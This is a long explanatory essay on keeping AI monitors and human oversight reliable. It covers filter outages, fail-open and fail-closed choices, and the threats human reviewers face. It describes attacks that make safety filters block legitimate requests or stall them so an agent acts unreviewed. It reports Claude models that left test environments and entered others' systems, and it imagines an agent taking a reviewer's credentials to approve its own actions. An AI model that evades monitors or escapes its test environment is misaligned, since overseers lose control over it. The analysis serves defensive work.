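Filters that read more text have more chances to be wrong. On the day of its December outage, Cloudflare tried to give all its customers the one-megabyte limit. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) reports a surge of wrongful blocks, after which the company returned to eight kilobytes for its Professional and Business plans and 128 for Enterprise. Only the free plan kept the full megabyte. The extra length may explain the surge. A megabyte contains 128 pieces of eight kilobytes, so a filter that wrongly flags one such piece in 10,000 will flag about 1.3 per cent of full-length requests. The lower limits reduce this problem but leave everything beyond them unchecked. An AI filter that reads long documents faces the same trade-off.

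Attackers can also cause wrongful blocks deliberately. Most research on attacking AI filters is about getting harmful text past them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed instead that adding short, harmless-looking text to users' prompts could make Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, reject over 97 per cent of legitimate requests. The requests included general questions, programming and mathematics.

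That figure depends on two conditions. The attacker needs a copy of the filter, which is easy here because anyone can download Llama Guard. The attacker also needs a way to add text to the victim's requests, such as tampering with a prompt template used across a company, and this is a real obstacle. An intruder with that much access could break the program outright, but Zhang and colleagues point out that induced blocking is harder to spot because it looks like an oversensitive filter. The victim may then switch the filter off, as some of Cloudflare's customers did, which may suit the attacker even better.

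A later attack works without the second condition. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that material an agent reads, such as a web page, can stall a language-model filter past its time limit. They tested this on ten online shopping tasks, giving the filter 30 seconds per check. When the filter failed open, one agent filled in payment details and submitted an order with no review. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks instead of the usual five.

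When the filter failed open, the agent completed six tasks, one more than without an attack. The difference is too small to mean much, but a company that watched only its completion rate would have seen nothing wrong. The shopping agent and the longest delays in its filter both involved GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two other models slowed down much less, so the size of the effect on current filters is uncertain. In another test, agents that shared a filter with the attacked one waited about two minutes.

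A company can detect many induced blocks by tracking the share of requests its filter refuses, since a jump from 1 per cent to 97 per cent is hard to miss. It can also send a few requests known to be harmless through the filter every minute and raise an alarm if any are blocked. Neither measure catches an attack on a single customer unless the company counts blocks per customer. An attacker may instead flood the human reviewers with false alarms to wear them down.

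### Staged updates

The two Cloudflare outages, the Google outage and the CrowdStrike outage each began with a change that reached nearly every machine at once. In a staged update, the operator sends the change to a small share of machines first and continues only if they keep working normally. A fault that stops 1 per cent of traffic for ten minutes does 1/1,800 as much damage as one that stops all traffic for three hours.

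Cloudflare already released its software in stages, first to its own employees and then to free customers, but it had exempted settings and rule files. Cloudflare reports that by May 2026 it had extended staged release to most settings changes, with an automatic return to the previous version if something goes wrong. It also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad change to one copy does not affect the others.

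Before extending a filter update, an operator should check for crashes and also compare how much the filter blocks with how much it blocked before. The older proxy returned no errors in November while it scored every visitor as a bot, so an alarm based on error rates would have missed the fault at every stage. Staged release also can't find a fault in code that never runs during the stages, as happened in Google's outage. The retailer could replay old emails through a new rule, then run it in log-only mode on live traffic for a day, and only then let it block requests for one agent.

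Rolling out changes more gradually slows the response to new attacks. Cloudflare hurried its December change because it expected criminals to exploit the React flaw. Even so, the company concluded in its *Code Orange* plan that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. An operator can keep a fast route for emergencies, as long as people don't start using it for routine changes.

Work to improve reliability can itself cause outages, much as Perrow would have expected. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, which it traces to a change that automated a risky manual task as part of the programme to prevent outages (Cloudflare, 2026).

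### The last known good configuration

A monitor can keep its previous settings and go back to them if the new ones don't work. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now tries it before failing open or closed. If the oversized bot file appeared today, the servers would refuse it and continue with the old one. They would let traffic through unscored only if they had no old file, as on a new machine. A bot model that is a few hours out of date still catches most bots, so using it is usually far better than failing open or closed.

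Old settings become less useful as attackers change their methods, though, and people may not notice because the monitor still seems to be working. The monitor should report the age of its settings and raise an alarm when they get too old. The program also has to detect when a new file is bad. It can easily detect too many rows or a missing value, but it would load a correctly written rule that happens to block every email containing the word "refund".

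### Time limits and missing verdicts

A filter that hangs does as much damage as one that crashes, so an operator has to limit how long each check may take. The examples in LiteLLM's documentation allow between five and 30 seconds. With a 30-second limit, an agent that makes 20 checked calls could spend ten minutes waiting for an unresponsive filter.

A circuit breaker reduces this delay. After several timeouts in a row, the gateway stops calling the filter, applies its fallback immediately, and tries the filter again every minute or so. Giving each agent its own share of the filter's capacity also prevents one stalled check from delaying the other agents. But a short time limit interrupts legitimate checks of long documents. The results of Zhou and colleagues show that a time limit only determines when the fallback begins, so someone still has to choose what the fallback is.

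If a system lets requests through when its filter fails, it has to show that the check didn't happen. On Azure OpenAI, a request can complete unfiltered when Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, and the service then puts an error in the filter's result. Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. A program that doesn't will treat an unfiltered answer as if it had passed the filter.

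### A reduced mode

When its monitor is down, a system can keep its harmless functions running and switch off the risky ones, rather than running normally or stopping completely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works roughly like this in its auto mode, in which a second model (the classifier) reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, skip the classifier. They therefore keep working during a classifier outage.

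According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide for Claude Code, an action doesn't run if the classifier can't reach a decision. The agent can try again or carry on with read-only work, and the user can switch to approving actions by hand. In a version that does the review on Anthropic's servers, the agent stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the classifier works but blocks too much, the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. This limits the harm from a run of wrongful blocks.

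The guide also describes a case in which one monitor blocks another. Claude Code sends the conversation to the classifier to review an action, but a separate safety filter on Anthropic's service may refuse the request because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying doesn't help because the conversation hasn't changed. Claude Code then denies the action but tells the model that the denial isn't a judgment about the action's safety. The user has to approve the action personally or start a new conversation.

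Asking the user works only when one is present. If the agent runs unattended and the conversation is too long for the classifier to check, the action generally doesn't run. The retailer's refund agent would be in the same position at three in the morning, with no one there to ask.

A fallback that nobody practises may also fail when it is needed. Cloudflare has set up emergency access to 18 important internal services, and in April 2026 more than 200 of its engineers took part in a drill. Such access gives attackers another way in, and an attacker might even cause an outage so that staff open it. Emergency access therefore needs its own strong login and a record of every use.

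### Open or closed, action by action

The retailer can do better by choosing whether to fail open or closed for each action separately, because a single setting for the whole agent treats an order look-up like a bank transfer. Let D be the loss from delaying an action until the filter is working again, p the probability that an unchecked action is harmful, and L the loss if it is. Failing open has the lower expected loss when p × L is smaller than D.

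On an ordinary day, perhaps one refund claim in 100 is false, so letting a 30-euro refund through unchecked costs the retailer 0.30 euros on average. Annoying an honest customer probably costs more. But if a fraudster has crashed the filter and is sending nothing but false claims, the expected loss per refund is close to 30 euros. The retailer can't assume the ordinary rate of false claims during an outage, because the outage may be part of the fraud. A cap on the total value of unchecked refunds limits the loss whatever the rate is.

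| Action of the refund agent | When the filter gives no verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Continue | Changes nothing, if the database itself checks who is asking |
| Send a standard acknowledgement | Continue | The text is fixed, so nobody can tamper with it through the model |
| Refund up to 30 euros to the card that paid | Continue up to 1,000 euros a week, then hold | The cap limits the loss, and the money goes back to the original card |
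| Refund to a new bank account | Hold for a person | The money is hard to recover |
| Send an email to an outside model without masking card numbers | Hold, or use a simple masking program inside the agent | Nobody can take the numbers back |

The cap has to apply per week rather than per outage. Otherwise, an attacker could crash the filter every morning and collect another 1,000 euros each time.

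Companies make different choices even for similar checks. After its June outage, Google promised to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks fails. That is reasonable for a usage limit, where the worst result is usually some unpaid use, but an identity check should block requests when it fails. Anthropic's gateway for company customers blocks requests when it can't read its spending records. This protects against a large bill if somebody is running models on a stolen account, but a fault in the accounting can stop everyone's work.

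Failing closed isn't always the cautious choice either. If the filter on a hospital's drug-ordering agent breaks down, letting orders through unchecked could give a patient the wrong dose, but blocking them could leave a patient without medicine. The fallback has to be a pharmacist, so the hospital must have one on duty with time to take over the agent's orders.

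## Human reviewers and outside auditors as targets

When a filter fails, the safest fallback is often a person, such as the reviewer who decides on a held refund or the pharmacist who takes over a drug order. Anyone who can trick, bribe or lock out that person can influence the decision without breaking any software. Reviewers' accounts are also worth stealing, because they give access to stored conversations and can often overrule the filters.

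In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers mostly studied whether human oversight works and neglected whether it is secure. Five of the seven researchers on the paper work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and the other two at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg. They examine this risk systematically using threat modelling, in which engineers describe a system, list the ways an attacker could abuse it and choose countermeasures.

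### Oversight as a data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows the parts of a system and the information that passes between them. It also marks privilege boundaries, where the rights of a person or program change. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege, so a reviewer who can stop an AI system has higher privilege than the system.

Their diagram has six parts, which fit the kettle example. The users are the retailer's customers, and the AI system is the refund agent. The oversight personnel are the reviewers, and the oversight IT system is the console that displays flagged cases. Above them is a "superior", such as their manager, and an external advisory board sends the reviewers guidelines. The reviewers, at the centre of the diagram, receive data from the agent and complaints from customers, send commands to the agent, and report to the manager.

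Privilege boundaries separate the customers from the agent and the reviewers. They also separate the reviewers from the agent, the manager and the advisory board. But there is no boundary between the reviewers and their console, so an intruder who gets into the console has a reviewer's powers.

The team identifies three ways for an attacker to get in: the users' login, the reviewers' login and the superiors' access. Companies may easily overlook the superiors' access. A fraudster who can pass as the manager may be able to get the refund released just by ordering it, without a reviewer's password.

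### Four conditions and six threats

Ditz and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need epistemic access, an understanding of the AI system and the consequences of intervening in it. They need causal power, the ability to change what the system does. They also need self-control, meaning that they direct their own actions, which a threat or exhaustion can prevent. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly. Reviewers can lose some of these without any attacker, for instance when they stop paying attention.

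The team sorts the threats into the six categories of STRIDE, an established scheme. To illustrate the threats, the team uses the example of an eye clinic where an AI system suggests diagnoses from retinal scans and doctors check them.

| Threat | Example in the eye clinic | Conditions undermined |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: acting under someone else's identity | A doctor gives a remote-access password to someone posing as IT support | Self-control |
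| Tampering: altering data or the system | A patient wears contact lenses designed to make the AI misread the scan | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation: doing forbidden things that nobody can trace | A visitor plugs in a USB device that types commands into the doctor's computer | All four |
| Information disclosure: reading data without permission | A visitor left alone in the consulting room copies patients' scans | None |
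| Denial of service: making the system unavailable | An attack disables the clinic's network, so the scanner still works but doctors can't check its results properly | Epistemic access, causal power |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra rights | Malicious software enters through the scanner's USB port and opens files that the AI system has no right to read | Causal power |

Spoofing undermines self-control because the system attributes the thief's actions to the doctor. Repudiation is the broadest category because the team includes bribery and coercion in it. Bribery gives reviewers the wrong intentions and coercion takes away their self-control. Either way, a reviewer who can edit the logs can hide what happened. The AI system may also be the attacker. An agent with badly secured tools might obtain a reviewer's credentials and approve its own actions.

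Information disclosure does not undermine any of the four conditions. Reviewers can make excellent decisions while someone copies everything on their screens, so a company that measures only how well its reviewers catch errors would see no sign of the theft.

Ditz and colleagues didn't test their theoretical model on a working oversight system. They also don't rank the threats by likelihood, so the contact lenses appear as urgent as the stolen password. They advise companies to estimate for themselves how easy each attack is and how much damage it could do. Their section on denial of service covers flooded networks and crashed software but not reviewers overwhelmed by thousands of false complaints, even though the diagram has a direct line from users to reviewers.

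### Twitter, July 2020

In July 2020, callers claiming to be from Twitter's IT department persuaded four employees to give up their login details, according to an investigation by New York's financial regulator, summarised by the law firm Hinshaw in *NYS DFS publishes its investigative report of the Twitter hack* (2020). TechTarget reported that the first employee had no access to the company's administrative tools. The attackers used that employee's login to read internal web pages about Twitter's systems, then targeted people who did have access. They also got past the company's two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.

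According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 of them, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. They used the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other famous people to advertise a cryptocurrency scam. SecurityWeek, citing the regulator's findings, reported that the attack lasted roughly 24 hours.

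Twitter's staff used the same tools to help customers and to review content that might break the platform's rules. Much of the case therefore applies to reviewers' consoles, although the reviewers weren't overseeing AI. The attack fits the German model's first category, spoofing, and Ditz and colleagues list phone calls among the likely methods. But their diagram gives all oversight staff the same privileges, so it leaves out the attackers' crucial step of moving from an employee with little access to others with much more. A company diagramming its own staff would have to add that detail.

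Twitter said that it already monitored the tools for misuse, audited permissions regularly and sent staff fake phishing scams as practice, but these measures did not stop the callers. The regulator blamed weak internal security. Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity lessons from the Twitter hack*.

After the attack, Twitter sharply limited access to its internal tools, brought forward several security projects, and worked on detecting improper access to its systems. The company warned that it would be slower to answer support requests and reported tweets until it had finished. Securing its reviewers' tools may therefore have delayed help for people who reported threatening messages that summer.

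### Coinbase, 2025

Criminals paid overseas customer support agents at Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, to hand over customers' records. Weiss and Roberts (2025) call it the biggest security incident in the company's history. It affected 69,461 people, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*. The records included photos of passports, dates of birth, account balances and transaction histories. The Defiant's *Coinbase rejects $20 million ransom* reports that the agents took no passwords, private keys or customer funds.

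The breach began on 26 December 2024, but Coinbase did not discover it until May 2025, according to CyberInsider's *Coinbase says insider data breach impacted over 69,000 users*. The criminals demanded 20 million dollars to keep the data private. Coinbase refused and offered a reward of up to the same amount for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It promised to reimburse affected customers and gave them a year of free identity protection.

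Coinbase expected the incident to cost $180 million to $400 million, including compensation and security upgrades, or about $2,600 to $5,800 per person affected. In December 2025, its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

The German model includes this attack but offers little protection against it. To counter repudiation, the category that includes bribery, Ditz and colleagues recommend training, tests by simulated attackers and greater transparency. Their only countermeasure specifically against information disclosure is encryption, which can't stop people whose job is to read the records. They also recommend intrusion detection and network management, but none of their six general countermeasures limits how many records one reviewer can open. They describe the list as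 a minimum, and such a limit is an obvious addition.

Coinbase's agents weren't overseeing AI either, but people who review an AI system's conversations need similar access to customers' data. Two famous cases can't replace the missing ranking of threats, since investigators and journalists pay most attention to spectacular failures. But they show that phone calls and bribes can work against large companies, which is a good reason to address those methods before attacks that use contact lenses.

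### An evaluator's access to Claude Mythos Preview

The German diagram has no obvious place for an outside evaluator or auditor. Its external advisory board sends guidelines but has no rights inside the system, while an evaluator has to use the model, often before its public release.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and let only selected companies use it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials.

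The group found the model by guessing its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, according to Bloomberg reporting reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. Details of that format had leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

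The story depends largely on one anonymous person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had found no sign that the activity extended beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems.

If the description is accurate, the contractor's credentials gave access to more than the work required. Guessing a model's address shouldn't help anyone if the system checks separately who may use each model. The case is direct evidence about oversight if the contractor was testing for safety. If the work was ordinary quality testing, the case is still relevant because a safety evaluator would need much the same account.

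Evaluators were also only a small part of the problem. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access to the model, which Lindner estimated meant thousands of people. Most of them would have been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software, not auditing Anthropic.

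Tests can also do harm without an intruder. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments. An outside evaluator who runs similar tests needs at least as much isolation as the developer, and may have less money to pay for it.

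### The White House timetable for auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are about to hire outside auditors under a voluntary agreement they signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes the agreement's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports.

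The agreement had no dates until the companies met government officials on 3 December. They then promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

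An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has minimum standards in place. The agreement calls for controls to stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, but the four layers that Mascellino describes include no similar duty to protect the auditor's accounts, notes or test environment. An auditor's unpublished report would be very useful to a thief looking for a model's weaknesses.

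### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The digital omnibus, which delays the Act's logging duties for these systems, should also delay the oversight requirement, until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. A diagnostic system like the one in the eye clinic would probably have the later date if it counts as a medical device.

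It is less clear whether this duty includes securing the oversight. Ditz and colleagues argue that a company can meet its oversight obligations only if the oversight is effective. If they are right, Article 14 indirectly requires some security. A reviewer loses causal power if an attacker blocks their console, and loses self-control if an attacker takes over their account.

That argument doesn't extend to keeping case files secret, because disclosing information doesn't undermine any of the four conditions. The clinic's doctors could oversee the AI system effectively while a bribed colleague sold every scan. Data protection law would have to protect the patients. A general duty to be effective also doesn't specify whether a company must require two approvals or how quickly it must cancel a contractor's account.

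### What safer reviewing costs

Two-person approval requires a second reviewer to confirm an action before it takes effect. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of their account or taking a bribe. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is 63 per cent, and to at least two, 26 per cent. Requiring two people therefore cuts the risk by more than half, but leaves it far above the 0.01 per cent a manager might expect from multiplying 1 per cent by 1 per cent.

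The real benefit may be smaller still, because a trick that works on one reviewer often works on the next. The callers who targeted Twitter fooled four employees, and the intruder at LiteLLM collected the tokens of both engineers who had to approve the release. The rule is stronger if the console picks the second reviewer at random. An attacker who controls two of 100 accounts would then get the other one as the second reviewer only once in 99 attempts on average, and refusals from the other reviewers would probably attract attention.

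Requiring a second approval can also delay an urgent intervention. If a hijacked refund agent issues 20 refunds a minute at 30 euros each, a ten-minute search for a second reviewer costs 6,000 euros. The retailer should therefore let any one reviewer stop the agent, but require two to restart it, raise its refund limit or export conversations. Someone who steals a single account could then cause an outage, but two honest reviewers could end it by restarting the agent.

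Narrow access limits what a bribed or deceived reviewer can give away. If reviewers can open only the 50 cases assigned to them each day, copying 69,461 customers' records would take one reviewer about 1,390 working days. Criminals in a case like Coinbase's would need about 15 bribed reviewers for 90 working days each, instead of perhaps a few with free access to the database. But an honest reviewer who notices that one bank account is receiving many refunds can't open the related cases and has to ask a colleague with wider access. The fraud continues in the meantime.

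A logged console records every case a reviewer opens and every command they give. It hardly slows anyone down, and it delays responses the least of the three measures. Reviewers must not be able to edit the record, or a bribed one could erase the evidence. Logging only helps if someone examines the entries, and a dishonest reviewer who works through assigned cases at a normal pace may leave nothing unusual to find. An invented customer is useful here too, because nobody has a legitimate reason to look up that name. The record also shows which customers are under suspicion, so it needs protection too.

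Auditors' access is harder to narrow. If the company chooses which conversations an auditor sees, the auditor may miss the worst ones and still approve the system. It is better to limit when and where auditors have access than what they can see. They can work inside the company's own environment, using accounts that expire when the audit ends, and take away their findings but not customers' conversations. For tests of unreleased models, each account should give access only to the models covered by the contract.

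When an auditor works on the company's own machines, the company can see what the auditor looks for and may hide problems before the next visit. The auditor should therefore draw random samples that the company can't predict, and keep a hash of the full log to detect later changes.

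## How people behave once a monitor is in place

A monitor can also mislead people even when nobody attacks or bribes them. Reviewers may watch less carefully because a program is also checking, and managers may take more risk because they feel protected. Staff and customers may believe the monitor covers more than it does. These forms of false assurance can reduce a monitor's benefit even while it works normally.

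### Missed events in a flight simulator

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid says, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

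Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, compares students who worked with an aid to students who worked without one. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of those six on average, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the instruction 65 per cent of the time.

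Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights, according to Aviation Today (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A reviewer who suspends an honest customer because of a fraud flag makes the same kind of error.

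Skitka suggests that people save effort where they can and treat the computer as a colleague who shares responsibility or as an authority. The questionnaires fit the idea of shared responsibility. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more false instructions (0.66). But they filled in the questionnaires after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

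In Skitka and colleagues' study, students with the aid scored higher overall than those without it, at 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Skitka and colleagues conclude that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of those 12 events. At these rates, the aid would have lowered the overall score only if it had been wrong about more than about one event in five, instead of one in eight.

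That calculation assumes that the aid is equally likely to fail regardless of how much damage a failure would do. A fraudster who discovers which emails the retailer's filter misses will send only those. The filter's average accuracy is then a poor guide to the losses, which depend on how well reviewers do when the filter flags nothing.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Experience protects only slightly against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten X-rays, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

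| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images without one. The suggestions were also wrong 30 per cent of the time, which is presumably more often than a hospital would accept.

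In a newer pilot study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely with the tool.

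The tool's false alarms did less damage. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy women whose images the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent. Readers could examine a mark and dismiss it, but they had nothing to examine when the tool left no mark. If reviewers of AI traffic behave similarly, they will treat unflagged traffic as cleared, even though nobody intended that. The study's ten readers and 60 selected cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

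### The Swedish screening trial

AI can bias radiologists and still help them find more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, the software assigned each image to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

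Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but chance could explain that difference. The radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

An example shows how these results fit with the experiments. Suppose radiologists working alone find 74 of 100 cancers. With software that marks 90 of the 100, they find 85 per cent of the marked cancers but only 39 per cent of the others, or about 80 in total. Automation bias makes them much worse on the ten cancers that the software missed, but the software's help with the other 90 more than makes up for this. The 74 is the Swedish result without AI, rounded, and the 39 per cent comes from the Nottingham study. The 90 and the 85 per cent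 are invented, so the real proportions in Sweden may have been different.

Experiments that feed people wrong advice therefore show that a danger exists, but not whether the aid does more harm than good. Finding that out requires comparing the whole system with and without the aid, as the Swedish team did. Their result doesn't carry over directly to security monitors, because fraudsters, unlike tumours, can study a filter and change what they do to avoid being flagged. A company should therefore repeat its own comparison using attackers who know about the monitor.

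### Ten true alarms among ten thousand

Cancer is also much more common in screening than misuse is in most AI traffic. On the trial's figures, about eight in 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer. The radiologists found between six and seven of them and also recalled about 15 healthy women, so roughly three in ten of the women recalled had cancer.

Suppose instead that ten requests in a million are harmful. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise about ten true alarms and 10,000 false ones. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, the share of alarms that are true is:

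p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person more than eight working weeks. A reviewer who closed every alarm unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so a manager who looked only at the share of correct decisions would notice nothing wrong.

When harmful requests are this rare, the false-alarm rate affects reviewers far more than the catch rate does. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 per cent hardly changes the queue, while cutting false alarms to a tenth makes each alarm almost ten times as likely to be true. Reviewers may even stop more attacks with a monitor that catches fewer. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the catch rate to 80 per cent but cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless requests. The queue then contains eight true alarms and about 100 false ones. If reviewers recognise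 95 per cent of the true alarms in this shorter queue but only half in the longer one, they stop between seven and eight attacks instead of about five.

A company can also send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate monitor before a person sees them. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about ten true alarms and 100 false ones. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

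### The alerts at Target

In late 2013, intruders stole 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target had recently installed a monitoring tool from the security company FireEye. According to a 2014 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, the tool raised an alarm on 30 November, before the stolen card data began to leave the company, and more alarms followed. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the warning to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. Target began responding only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

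The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. That was understandable for a shop before Christmas, since a false alarm could interfere with its tills. The tool could therefore help only if somebody acted on its alerts. Target later said its team had looked at the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up.

An outsider can't tell whether the team was careless or overwhelmed without knowing how many other alerts it handled that week. The case also isn't evidence that the monitor increased Target's risk, because without it the company would have had no alarm. Target had less protection than it believed, and it had paid about $1.6 million for the tool.

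### Keeping reviewers alert

In a second experiment in her report to NASA, Skitka tested possible remedies in the same simulator. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no measurable effect, and neither did training that told students they must check every instruction. Students whose training explained automation bias followed 2.6 of six false instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the normal training. But this training did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

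Training therefore seems to help reviewers question a flag more than it helps them notice a missing one. Reading a random sample of unflagged requests also helps little when misuse is very rare. In the example above, the monitor misses one harmful request in every ten million, so a reviewer could read unflagged requests for years without finding a harmful one.

Planted cases are more practical. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, then tell the screeners whether they noticed. The retailer could similarly add invented refund frauds to its review queue, some with a flag and some without. With 100 planted frauds among the 10,000 alarms, about one alarm in 90 would deserve attention, instead of one in 1,000. The retailer would also find out how many frauds its reviewers miss. But reviewers would spend time on fake cases, and someone would have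 to make sure no real money went out. The retailer would also need to change the invented frauds regularly so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them by their style.

### Sagan's argument about guards

Companies often respond to missed alarms by adding more monitors or more people. Similarly, after the attacks of September 2001, experts told the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure through shared faults, shirking and overcompensation.

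A shared fault disables several protections at once or allows one bad component to defeat the rest. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Similarly, each additional guard adds a chance of hiring someone who works for the attackers. In an AI oversight layer, each new moderation service adds another company that can leak prompts or return altered text.

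Shirking means that people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. Sagan illustrated it with a model in which a guard working alone has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attacker, and each additional guard lowers every guard's individual chance by 15 percentage points. In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) compared this with models in which each additional guard reduces the others' chance by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

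| Number of guards | Each extra guard costs the others 15 points | Each extra guard costs the others 15% of their current chance | Each extra guard costs the others 5% of their current chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. In the others, extra guards help at first and then make little difference for a while. Bunn finds it implausible that extra guards would make a force useless, because many sites employ large guard forces. He also points out that no public data show which version is right, and that extra guards can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, and a force of 20 can cope with one traitor better than a force of five.

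Skitka's second experiment provides a small test of shirking. Some students worked in pairs, and both partners were responsible for watching the instruments. Students missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce, and the pairs did no better than people working alone. If both partners had watched as carefully as a student working alone and made their mistakes independently, a pair would have missed only about 10 per cent. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so distraction may partly explain the result. Both partners also had the same aid and may have relied on it in the same way.

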